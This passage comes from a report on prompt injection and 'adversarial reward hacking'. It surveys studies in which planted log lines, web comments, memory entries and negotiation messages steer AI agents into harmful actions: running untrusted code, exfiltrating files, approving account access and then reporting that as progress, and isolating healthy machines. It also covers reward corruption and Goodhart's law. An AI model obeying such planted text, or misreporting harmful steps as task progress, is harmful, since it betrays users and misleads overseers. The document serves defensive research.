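A small outside test also found more successful attacks than one would expect from the 0.41%. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked the agent ten times to summarise a simple software project that contained an attack. The agent carefully inspected the suspicious program and refused to run it in two cases, and safety classifiers reacted in four. In some of the other runs, it executed untrusted code without asking. veganmosfet thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8. The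 two results don't contradict each other, because someone searching for a successful attack will naturally report one that works.

LogJack and Tenet's demonstrations predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Given the progress between earlier generations, LogJack's attacks would probably work less well on these models, though an attacker who tailored the text to them might do better.

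### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attackers have started to target agents through the text they read. In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw filed two hostile issue reports on a public Datadog software project, where an agent running on Claude sorted incoming reports. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarises Datadog's description of the attack, the attacker wanted the agent to relabel every report, give the attacker's account control over parts of the code, and post a message to the company's chat. Claude replied that the report was malicious and carried on with its normal work.

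Claude described the text as trying to make it ignore its instructions, so this was closer to an override injection than to a planted shortcut. The injection's failure is weak evidence about how the same agent would have handled a believable bug report with a harmful fix.

Shah mentions an earlier attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The attacker got instructions into the assistant's software telling it to delete stored data and shut down servers. That attack was also real, but it involved tampering with the product itself, which the attacker in adversarial reward hacking can't do.

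Tenet's attacks, by contrast, were demonstrations. The OECD's incident monitor recorded no actual incidents when it covered the company's launch in June 2026. The lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for most attacks, because the agent uses permissions it already has and security software detects only authorised actions. In the Cloudflare scenario, the agent would also report to the analyst that it had fixed the problem.

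## Can an agent built to protect a system be steered into harming it?

An attacker can make a security agent do damage by faking an intrusion. The agent can disconnect a machine, block an internet address or lock an account, and any of these may be the right response to a real intrusion. If the intrusion is fake, the same response cuts off healthy machines or real users. Suppose the online shop has a second agent that watches for break-ins. If a stranger makes the payment server look as if an intruder controls it, the agent disconnects the server and the shop can't take payments.

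In some ways this is easier than fooling the repair agent. The stranger doesn't need to supply an insecure program, because the disconnection is itself the harm. The repair agent also often recognised override injections as malicious, but signs of hostility are less likely to spoil an attack on a security agent, because it is looking for them.

### Forged log entries before AI

Simple programs had this weakness long before language models. Fail2ban reads a server's logs and blocks internet addresses that seem to be attacking the server, for example by repeatedly failing to log in. Its rules pick the address out of each suspicious log line, but visitors supply part of that line. According to Tenable's *CVE-2006-6302* (2006), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, Fail2ban 0.7.4 and earlier misread login logs, so a stranger could get someone else's address blocked by putting it in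 a login name.

The same mistake recurred elsewhere. Tenable's *CVE-2007-4321* describes it in versions up to 0.8, where it involved a different part of the login exchange. GCVE's *CVE-2013-2178* (2013) reports it in the rules for a popular web server, in versions before 0.8.10. An advisory by Allar (2014) for CERT, which coordinates the reporting of software flaws, describes it in the rules for two mail programs, in versions before 0.8.11.

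Allar's advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. The attacker needs no account to exploit it. The attacker can't read or change any data, so the whole score comes from the loss of service, which Fail2ban itself causes by shutting out legitimate users.

Fail2ban had treated text from a visitor as if the server had written it, so its developers could fix each case with a stricter rule for reading the log. Stricter rules don't work as well for AI agents, because a false story planted in the log can mislead an agent without breaking the log's format.

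### Defenders trained by reinforcement learning

Some researchers want to replace fixed rules like Fail2ban's with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. An early study, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), considered an attacker who interferes during the agent's training. The attacker could either reverse the sign of some rewards, for example in 5% of the agent's experiences, or make one healthy machine look compromised and one compromised machine look healthy. Both are forms of poisoning and require direct access to the agent's training data.

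Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, considered that much access unrealistic. Owners can protect their logs with cryptography, and an attacker powerful enough to rewrite them would have little need to fool the AI first. Their attacker instead controls some machines on the network and can act only through them. The logs record those actions accurately, as the runner's observations did in the robot contests.

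The test used a simulated network of ten machines. The attacker tried to steal valuable files, and the defender saw counts of events such as file transfers and failed logins. At each step the defender could isolate a machine or move it to a "honey network", a fake network for trapping intruders. The defender earned more reward for trapping the attacker than for isolating it, and was penalised for acting against machines that were behaving normally.

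The best of three learning algorithms usually trapped the attacker in the fake network when the attacker used only known techniques. When the researchers let the attacker mix in actions that resembled those of ordinary users, the same algorithm failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real files most of the time. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021), a follow-up position paper, concludes that such defenders are "vulnerable to simple deception".

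The experiment supports that conclusion, but it shows an attacker avoiding a defence rather than provoking one. The deception also took place during training, so it's closer to poisoning than to misleading a trained agent. However, Molina-Markham and colleagues outline how an attacker could induce a specific response. The attacker would calculate which observations would push the defender towards the attacker's goal, then work out which actions on the captured machines would produce them. They left a full investigation for future work.

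Burbano's work-in-progress paper, *WIP*, analyses a "meta-attacker" who has already compromised part of an autonomous defence agent and uses that part to steer the system's defences. Such an attacker needs much more access than a stranger has. The analysis is meant to help owners find the parts of their defences that would give an attacker the most leverage, so they can protect those first.

An attacker with only a little influence may need several steps. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) models this for systems in which computers control physical equipment. If one false reading is enough to produce the result the attacker wants, the attacker faces the familiar problem of tricking a machine-learning model. If the attacker fully controls the defender's actions, it only has to find the shortest route to that result. Between these two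 cases, the attacker needs its own policy for choosing, in each state of the defender, the manipulation that makes the result easier to reach later. At the shop, one false alarm might get the agent to move payments to a backup server, and a second might get it to disconnect the backup.

Few tests would reveal whether a defending agent can be steered into harming the system it protects. According to *Trident* (2026), existing benchmarks for learned defenders use scripted attackers that don't adapt to the defender.

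### OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested language-model agents on simulated break-ins. In each one, an attacker sends a deceptive email, uses stolen login details, moves to other machines, reaches valuable data and tries to send it out. Another language model plays the attacker but can choose only among moves that fit the script. The defending agent has 15 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates.

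The agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, and contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. Each piece of evidence has a source and a trust label of untrusted, corroborated or verified. Every scenario also contains injected text meant to influence the agent's use of its tools. Barnes scored containment on what the agent did, so a good written report couldn't make up for isolating the wrong machine.

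Four leading models of the time each went through 40 incidents. The fourth column of this table follows from Barnes's figures:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of incidents with containment that included a wrong one | Containments after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
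| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The false-positive rate in the third column is the share of incidents with at least one wrong containment, so GPT-5.2's 82.5% doesn't mean that 82.5% of its containments were wrong. All four models found the real threat when they acted, and made roughly four wrong containments for every ten correct ones. In a real company, they would have stopped the attacker but also taken down some healthy services.

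The fifth column shows whether the agents checked the evidence before they acted. Barnes counted a containment as checked only if the agent had first fetched trusted evidence about that machine, domain or user. GPT-5.2 skipped this check in more than 60% of its containments, and even DeepSeek skipped it in almost half.

Barnes describes GPT-5.2 as uncalibrated, meaning its willingness to act doesn't match how often it is right, and Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated. The evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks. Sonnet made fewer mistakes mainly because it acted in fewer incidents. When it acted, it made a mistake in 18 of 25 incidents (72%), compared with 33 of 40 (83%) for GPT-5.2. A gap that small could easily be chance. Sonnet also waited more than six steps longer than GPT-5.2 before acting, but was hardly more likely to have checked its target.

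Sonnet's caution also meant that it contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, although each had a real attacker. GPT-5.2 acted every time, typically before the attacker had moved to other machines.

The paper is inconsistent about the test set. It lists 60 evaluation scenarios, 20 of them at standard difficulty, but reports results for 40 standard scenarios. If the models were tested on some scenarios twice, the results are less certain than they would be with 40 different ones.

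### Easy to provoke or easy to outrun

A defender that acts quickly on weak evidence is easy to provoke, and one that waits is easy to outrun. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) notes that such trade-offs between security and normal operations make a system's resilience hard to measure. A small example with invented costs shows how the trade-off works. An alarm has gone off about the shop's payment server, and the security agent can disconnect it at once or check first:

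| | The intrusion is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect at once | 10 | 10 |
| Check first | 50 | 0 |

The 10 is the value of sales lost while the server is offline. Checking always gives the right answer in this example, but if the intrusion is real, the intruder does another 40 of damage before the agent disconnects the server. If p is the probability that the intrusion is real, disconnecting at once costs 10 and checking costs 50p on average. Under the expected-score model, the agent should therefore disconnect at once when p is above 20%.

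An attacker who wants to provoke the agent has to push its estimate past that threshold. If the loss from a delay is 100 instead of 50, because the server holds more valuable data, the threshold falls to 10%. So the agent will cut off a machine on weaker evidence if an intruder could do more damage there, unless taking that machine offline would also do more harm.

The same threshold can be expressed as four false alarms for every real intrusion. Below that ratio, disconnecting at once is the better policy. An attacker who can plant alarms freely can easily exceed it. If the owner responds by making the agent check first, the attacker can stop planting alarms and break in, with more time before the agent reacts.

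An agent should act more readily when its response is easy to undo. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose rules for which actions a security agent may take on its own. They separate actions that the owner can quickly reverse, such as isolating one machine, from high-impact ones, such as revoking login credentials across a whole organisation. If a quick reversal cuts the damage from a false alarm at the shop from 10 to 2, the threshold for disconnecting the server drops to about 5%. Attackers will provoke disconnections more often, but each one will do a fifth of the damage.

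Kang and colleagues would also stop the agent from containing threats automatically during maintenance and data migrations, when normal work can look like an attack. This prevents some false alarms, but an intruder who learned the schedule could attack while the agent has to wait for a person.

OpenSec awards 1 point for a correct containment and deducts 0.5 for a wrong one, so an agent maximizes its expected score by acting whenever it is more than a third sure. Barnes also capped the penalties for wrong containments, so beyond a certain number they don't lower the score. DeepSeek therefore earned the highest average score, 3.45, despite wrong containments in 65% of incidents, and Sonnet earned the lowest, 2.37. Barnes acknowledges that an agent can score well while behaving in ways that would be unacceptable in practice. The scoring also doesn't penalize failing to contain an attack, so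 it can't show whether waiting was worth it.

### The attacker's evidence or poor calibration

Security agents can make these mistakes without an attacker. In an illustrative scenario from Kang and colleagues, an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which cuts off a service that customers use. The server really is renaming the files, but the agent doesn't know that this is part of a large data migration the owner approved.

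OpenSec provides a rough way to separate the two causes. Barnes recorded an injection violation when an agent's tool call included a detail, such as a machine's name, that had appeared only in injected text. Obvious override injections produced violations in 0% to 7% of incidents, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 25% for text that fitted the situation and 0% to 10% for complex or multilingual text. As in the experiments on repair agents, text that suited the agent's work was the most effective.

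Violations were much less common than wrong containments, and for every model, most incidents with a wrong containment had no violation. GPT-5.2's three violation rates add up to 32%, so even if no two violations fell in the same incident, at least half of all its incidents had a wrong containment and no violation. The same calculation gives at least 25% for Sonnet, 30% for Gemini and 35% for DeepSeek.

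Most of the mistakes therefore didn't come from copying a target out of the attacker's text, and poor calibration is the most likely explanation for many of them. The attacker's text could still have contributed, because an injected warning might make an agent more inclined to act without naming the machine the agent then isolates. The violation count would not include such cases. The count may also include harmless tool calls, such as a search for a planted name.

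An agent that isolates machines on weak evidence will cause disruption almost whenever something looks wrong, so anyone who can raise an alarm can trigger that disruption. But the attacker may not get to choose which machine goes offline. The violations are closer to adversarial reward hacking because the agent acts on a target that the attacker supplied.

Training with random errors can prepare a defender for faulty sensors, but may not prepare it for an attacker, who won't spread false alarms at random. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), one version of a reinforcement learning defender trained with a 1% rate of random false alarms and missed attacks. When an agent in that experiment disabled a machine, the software deleted that machine and its links to attack steps from the agent's database. A defender that disabled a machine by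 mistake could therefore lose the evidence that would have exposed the error.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a gate, an extra test that a disruptive action must pass. The paper proves that adding a gate can't increase the rate of mistaken disruptive actions when the telemetry is normal. This helps with poor calibration, but an attacker who knows the test can try to plant evidence that satisfies it.

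Barnes also trained a small Qwen model with rewards that penalised both wrong containments and injection violations. After training, the model still made a wrong containment in 70% of incidents and committed a violation in 37.5%. Barnes calls this work preliminary, and the result doesn't rule out that better training would help.

Answering this directly would require running the same incidents with and without the injected text. Every OpenSec scenario contains injected text, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the harmless items that Shah included in LogJack. GPT-5.2's 82.5% error rate was measured with injected text present, and its rate without that text could be almost as high or much lower.

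## Does the same method work on agents that browse the web?

Text planted on web pages can steer browser agents much as false log entries steer repair agents. In tests, this text has led agents to turn on a user's camera and to approve a stranger's access to an account. Success rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the attacker's access and how well the text fits the task.

### Why web agents are exposed

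A web agent has to read text written by strangers, whereas a repair agent does so only by accident. If a user asks a web agent to choose a hotel, the most useful information may be in the guest reviews, which almost anyone can write. Filtering out all untrusted text would also remove information the agent needs for the task.

Planted advice also looks less odd on a web page than in a log, because web pages routinely include instructions to log in, accept a notice or go to a newer version of the page. The attacker can guess the agent's objective from the page it is on. An agent on a hotel's page has probably been asked to summarise the page, compare hotels or book a room.

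Many web agents work in a browser where the user is already signed in to email and other accounts. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) points out that an agent bypasses this separation because it can read text on one site and then act on another.

Planted text still seems to be rare on the open web. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. That average is a poor estimate of the risk on a page where an attacker expects agents.

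### Comments on a travel website

Shapira and colleagues set up a travel website where visitors could post comments and images. They posted task-aligned injections there and asked four agents to do ordinary jobs, such as summarising a page.

The failures depended on each agent's access. Do Browser runs inside the user's own browser. It joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on, and stated in its written reasoning that the purpose was to produce a better summary. It also exposed a saved Facebook password and posted a false confession of theft from a test Twitter account. Browser Use, which can read files on the user's computer, sent one to the attacker. OpenOperator runs on a remote machine with no access to the user's accounts, but it reloaded the page until it crashed. OpenAI's Operator summarised New York City instead of the page it had open.

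The study lists nine kinds of harm. Four of them need no special access: ending the task early, endless loops, redirection to another site and false answers.

Shapira and colleagues measured success rates on only one of the four agents, Browser Use, running it 20 times for each combination of attack and model. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Redirection and denial of service worked 90% to 100% of the time, and file theft and social media posts 80% to 100%. The researchers reworded some of the harder attacks, so the rates reflect what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than how often a first attempt works.

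Operator was harder to fool. It usually asked for confirmation before posting a comment, unless the user had told it to handle everything alone. It also raised fewer warnings when planted text was phrased as a recommendation than as an order. The study gives no counts for either observation. Because it doesn't compare its attacks with override injections, it can't show how much the attacks' fit with the task contributed to their success.

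### Opinions, facts and altered plans

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) did compare text that fitted the task with text that didn't, but its attacker had much more access. A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent has to store its notes outside the model. The attacker can edit those notes, for example through a malicious browser extension or badly protected cloud storage, but can't change the web pages or the user's request.

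Their main target was Agent-E, which uses one model to write and review a plan and another to operate the browser. Adding the attacker's steps to this plan is called plan injection. The researchers ran 15 tasks of each kind five times, with GPT-4o as the planner. They either inserted a step directly, with no link to the user's task, or tied it to the task:

| Attacker's aim | Direct insertion | Task-aligned text |
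|---|---|---|
| Steer an opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% |
| Get a false factual answer | 0% | 18.7% |
| Leak private data | 0% | 35.6% |

Fitting the text to the task helped in every case, but whether the question asked for an opinion or a fact mattered more. The agent would name Rebecca Black's pop song "Friday" as the most influential tech product, but it usually rejected false answers to factual questions, such as which country has the most people.

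The expected-score model suggests why. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that India has the most people, and then reads a contrary claim with a likelihood ratio of 30, the same as the log line in the shop example. It would still be 97% sure about India. If it had been undecided between two products, a claim of the same strength would make it 97% sure of the attacker's choice.

A checkable answer therefore protects an agent only if the agent already knows the answer or checks it. GPT-4o could have answered many factual questions from memory, so this experiment can't show whether it relied on memory or checked. A server fault also has a factual cause, but the repair agents accepted false causes in 90% of trials, probably because they had little to compare them with.

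The opinion results make the agent look a little worse than it should. Many opinion questions have no correct answer, and the false step was in the agent's own plan, which it has more reason to trust than a stranger's comment. The same text on a web page might well have worked less often.

Getting agents to leak private data was harder because leaking data has little to do with most tasks. Patlan and colleagues raised the success rate from 35.6% to 53.3% by adding a chain of steps that led from the user's task to the attacker's. For a recipe search, the steps could go from recipes to nearby restaurants and then to the user's address. In a second test, on 45 tasks from real websites, Browser Use leaked data in 19% of trials with an unrelated step, 31% with a related step and 63% with a chain of steps.

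### Attacks spread over several steps

An attacker can also build such a chain from web pages, emails and documents, without touching the agent's notes. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that use tools such as email and calendars. One model broke the harmful task into small actions and linked them to the user's task. For example, an agent adding a calendar event gets a reason to search the user's email, and the search gives it a reason to send a message. A second model wrote the planted text and revised it based on the agent's responses.

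They compared this attack, which had up to five turns, with a single message that told the agent to put the attacker's task first:

| Model | Single message | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 82% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The result for GPT-5.1 is the most worrying, because anyone who tested it only with single messages would have thought it was almost immune. Gemini was about equally vulnerable to both attacks.

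The two attacks also differed in wording, and only the longer one adapted to the agent. But the number of turns seems to matter too, since success against GPT-4o rose steadily as Jiang and colleagues allowed more turns, reaching about 80% at five. Part of that rise may come simply from having more attempts.

This attacker can watch the agent and change the planted text in response, which makes it stronger than someone who posts a comment and leaves. In the published example, the text also imitates messages from the user and the system, so some of the attacks may have succeeded more because of the impersonation than because the text offered a convincing next step.

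Although some attacks in the benchmark never succeeded against Claude, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time when the planted text entered the agent's long-term memory as false user preferences.

### Approving access the user never mentioned

A single extra step can be enough if it gives the attacker lasting access. Hossen tested agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in two scenarios. In one, the user wants a summary of a page about exporting billing data. According to a two-sentence note on the page, an access review is holding up the export. The review is a consent screen on another site where the account holder can give an outside program access to the account. In the other, the user asks the agent to finish any pending setup tasks in a guide, which lists an attacker's web address as the destination for the account's billing events.

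The agents did what the attacker wanted in all 73 runs without a defence, giving approval in 53 and registering the address in 20. They did neither in any of the 92 runs where harmless text replaced the note. In all 53 approvals, the consent screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". The agents then reported the approval as progress on the task.

Hossen compares the agent to a "confused deputy", a term from 1988 for a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another. In the original case, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a company's billing file. Someone named that file as the place to save the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. Similarly, a browser agent has the user's authority, and the page's author chooses what the agent uses that authority on.

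The 73 runs repeat just two notes, so they measure how reliably those notes work, not how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed. A less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4. The 20 registrations are also less clearly the agent's mistake, because the user had asked it to do whatever the guide listed.

The test sites' addresses may also have affected the results, because they contained "localhost", which indicates a site on the tester's own computer. Seip and colleagues found that models notice such addresses and correctly conclude that the site is a mock. Some agents may have approved the request because they thought it would have no real consequences.

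Telling Haiku 4.5 that only the user's request could authorise access made little difference. It still approved in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction, and a drop that small could easily be chance. The same instruction cut approvals to 1 in 10 on another version of the pages, but that version used standard consent wording and its code marked the note as untrusted, a label real attackers won't add.

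A more specific request helped one of the models by giving it something to check the consent page against. In Hossen's test, the user asked the agent to approve access to one named account, but the page was for access to another. Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all 5 runs. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and refused in all 8, although it had approved every time when the user asked only for a summary.

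Blocking the approval didn't always stop the attacker's request. In 49 of 53 runs where the service rejected the approval, the agent's final report told the user to approve the access as a next step. A user who trusts the agent might then approve it by hand.

### Agents that buy and sell

When an agent negotiates for its user, the other party can mislead it directly. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had six models play four economic games against an opponent that ran on GPT-5.2. The opponent began with plain instructions to maximise its own profit. A search program then wrote variations of those instructions without being given a list of attacks, tested them against the target model and kept the most profitable ones.

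In the bargaining game, two players divide 100, and each has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves a profit of 40 to share. Both players get zero if they don't agree. Before the search, the opponent made about 20, half the profit. After the search, the opponent averaged between 39 and 65, depending on the target.

If the opponent's profit is above 40, the target lost money on a deal it could have refused. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of the 100 and lost 25. GPT-5.2 limited the opponent's profit the most, but the published averages imply that it refused a deal in only 7 of 20 games and lost about 20 in each of the others.

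Some of the opponent's tactics relied on false information rather than hard bargaining. In one example, it claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares, so that an offer of 5 was really an offer of 95. A target that believed this would accept to increase its own profit. This is very close to adversarial reward hacking, because the target's objective stays the same and only its belief is false.

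Wang and colleagues say that the opponents didn't rely mainly on prompt injection. But in several of their examples, the opponent openly tells the target to disregard its instructions, so the scores count ordinary overrides as well as deception.

In the trading game, the target rents out a computer chip for a day. The rental costs it 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. Five of the six targets charged less than their cost on average. In another game, the target is more like a buyer who overpays. Two players can jointly fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 and lost 30 in every game, while its opponent paid nothing.

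The opponent could practise against an unchanging target and see its profit after every game, which a real trader may not be able to do. The study didn't test Claude. In a separate simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that smaller models such as GPT-4o were vulnerable to prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

### Extra harm or a wrong answer

A steered agent may finish the user's task and do something harmful along the way, or it may give the user the attacker's answer instead of the right one. Seip and colleagues tested both on agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They also included attacks that asked for an action the task didn't need. These are the success rates without a defence:

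| What the planted text does | Tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a separate action | 42 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Presents harm as a necessary step | 65 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Replaces a value the task needs | 78 | 43.6% | 38.5% |

The Qwen figures are somewhat inflated because they count a task as a success if any of three runs succeeded, while GPT-5.6-Luna had one run per task. The three sets also used different tasks and, in part, different websites. But the pattern holds on a copy of Reddit that all three sets used. Requests for a separate action never worked there, while steps presented as necessary worked in at least 13% of tasks, and replacing a value sometimes worked too.

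Vague requests from the user seemed to make the attacks easier. With GPT-5.6-Luna, attacks presented as necessary steps succeeded in 43% of tasks with a vague request (6 of 14) and 36% with a specific one (9 of 25). These are far too few tasks to rule out chance.

When the harm was an extra step, the user usually still got what they had asked for. GPT-5.6-Luna completed the user's task in 64 of 65 cases and the attack succeeded in 25, so in at least 24 cases the agent both finished the task and took the harmful step. A user who checked only the finished work would probably have seen nothing wrong, and the same goes for the user whose agent joined a stranger's video meeting to improve its summary. Catching this kind of harm requires a record of what the agent did.

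A replaced value usually makes the agent fail at the user's task, for example by sending an email to a lookalike address or installing a malicious copy of a program. Seip and colleagues also tried ten hard tasks on two Claude models with Anthropic's usual safeguards. Sonnet 5 fell for two of the attacks, both times sending a sales report to someone posing as a colleague. Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every task, but with so small a sample, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 30%.

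A user who knows the right address or program can spot a wrong one in the result. The repair agents' false diagnoses were also wrong answers, but an engineer would have had to investigate the fault again to find that out.

An attacker may also change what the agent is trying to achieve. In one attack from Jiang and colleagues, product descriptions gradually shift a shopping agent's priority from low prices to something else, such as a particular brand. This worked on GPT-5.1 in 73.7% of cases, compared with 21.5% for the attack that added a harmful task. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 15.8% and 43.1% respectively, so resistance to one attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to the other.

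Changing the agent's goal is not adversarial reward hacking, but the user may not be able to tell from the purchase alone whether the agent's goal or its beliefs changed.

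## Is this the same fault as specification gaming?

The two faults are usually different. An agent that games its specification has the wrong objective, and would keep gaming the specification however much it knew. The shop's repair agent had a reasonable objective but a false belief, and would probably have left the older program alone if it had known who recommended it. The faults are related, though, because both start with an agent that picks whatever looks best by an imperfect measure.

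### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, credits Manheim and Garrabrant with identifying four ways this happens. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives short definitions of all four. The examples here come from the shop, whose owner wants a healthy website but can only measure failed requests:

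- **Regressional:** the measure is a noisy version of the goal, so the repair with the best reading owes part of its lead to luck.
- **Extremal:** the measure and the goal agree over the usual range but not at the extremes. Fewer failed requests is good news until the agent gets the number to zero by closing the website.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal usually move together, but changing the measure does nothing for the goal. Switching off the alert repairs nothing.
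- **Adversarial:** someone else knows the measure and manipulates it for their own ends.

Noise makes an agent overestimate the option it picks, and more noise makes that option worse on average. Suppose the agent measures ten possible repairs and picks the one with the highest reading. The true values and the errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen repair's reading is 2.2 above that of a typical repair, but its true value is only 1.1 above. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 instead, its reading is 6.3 above and its true value only 0.4 above.

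*Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest of the four to beat, because an agent can use Bayes' rule to discount noisy readings. Very large errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often these errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

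Even if large errors hardly ever happen by chance, an attacker can plant a log line that produces a very large one exactly where the agent is looking.

### Why a known objective invites manipulation

In adversarial Goodhart, one party changes something in the world so that another party's predictable optimisation produces a result the first party wants. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of Enron, an American energy company. Some electricity markets use a program that sets prices and production by known criteria. A company that owns power plants or power lines can time its maintenance so that the program sets prices that favour the company, as Enron legally did. The company needs to know how the program will respond to accurate figures, but it doesn't need access to the program or any false figures. When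 an objective is better known, other people can gain more by changing the conditions under which it is optimised.

In one of Manheim's simplified models of this, the victim picks the option with the highest reading, and the opponent steers it towards options with noisy readings. In the calculation above, raising the noise from 1 to 4 would cut the victim's gain by about two thirds, although the opponent hasn't forged any readings.

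In another model, the victim's measure is G + X, where G is what the victim wants and X is something irrelevant that also raises the measure. The opponent ties its own aim to X. For example, suppose the shop's agent prefers repairs whose descriptions match the wording of the alert. Matching descriptions normally have nothing to do with break-ins, but if an attacker gives an insecure program such a description, the agent will favour that program. Manheim calls the opponent's strategy "purely parasitic", because it would achieve nothing without the victim's choices.

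None of this requires the opponent to lie. In financial markets, for example, a trader can make real trades that start a price movement and lure other traders into buying. A trader can also mislead others by posting orders and quickly cancelling them, which is illegal. Manheim classes the cancelled orders as input spoofing, which means manufacturing false evidence for a victim. A related method, filtering, hides true evidence, for example by discouraging reviews from the customers most likely to complain. It can work even where an opponent can't forge evidence.

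Manheim defines spoofing and filtering for data that a victim learns from, so his original versions are closer to poisoning. The shop's agent had finished training, but it still had to judge one incident from the records it read, and a false record misled it. Manheim's "active" version of spoofing is even closer to the shop's case, because the victim decides which data to collect and the opponent makes a poisoned source look especially useful, as an error log looks to a repair agent.

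The attack on the shop therefore combines two of the failures Manheim describes. The stranger could predict the agent's choice because the agent's objective was easy to guess, and used false evidence to change that choice.

### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, developed a mathematical model in which the agent can receive the wrong reward for any reason. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward R̂(s), which is what the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

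> R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In states where nothing is wrong, C leaves the reward unchanged. In the boat race, C turned a true reward of zero into a high one whenever the boat circled in the lagoon. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then gives the maximum reading, so C turns any true reward into 1.

Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can reliably overcome reward corruption without some assumption about what the corruption can look like. Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the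 other.

So every agent's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows which world it is in, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The cleaning robot might treat the shower reward as corrupt and bake cakes instead, but its observations don't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

Distrusting the observed reward doesn't solve the problem, even in much easier worlds. Everitt and colleagues limited the number of corrupt states, let the agent move around freely and made good states plentiful. In some of these worlds, an agent that treated the observed reward only as evidence of the true one still did as badly as an agent that simply chased the observed reward. It had no way to find out which rewards were false. With ten states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

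The agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot can read the shower's reward only in the shower, where the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can recover the true rewards if it can also learn about each state from elsewhere, for example from a person's choices or stories. It needs either one source it knows is safe or more than 2q sources, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt. With 2q + 1 sources, at most q are wrong and at least q + 1 are right, so the agent can go with the majority.

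The same reasoning suggests that if an outsider can influence two of the shop's records, a repair agent needs to compare at least five relevant records, or consult one that only the shop's engineers can write to. In the experiments on repair agents, the alert and the log agreed, but the attacker had caused both. Real records would be harder to use, because the theorem assumes that every uncorrupted source gives the exact truth or nothing, whereas telemetry is noisy and much of it is irrelevant to the cause of a fault.

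Everitt's model also differs from the shop example because its agent knows what state it is in but may receive the wrong reward for it. The shop's agent was wrong about the state, because it misunderstood what had caused the failures. The state-adversarial model from reinforcement learning research therefore fits the log line better, though either mistake can make a harmful action look best.

### Two kinds of fault, with and without an attacker

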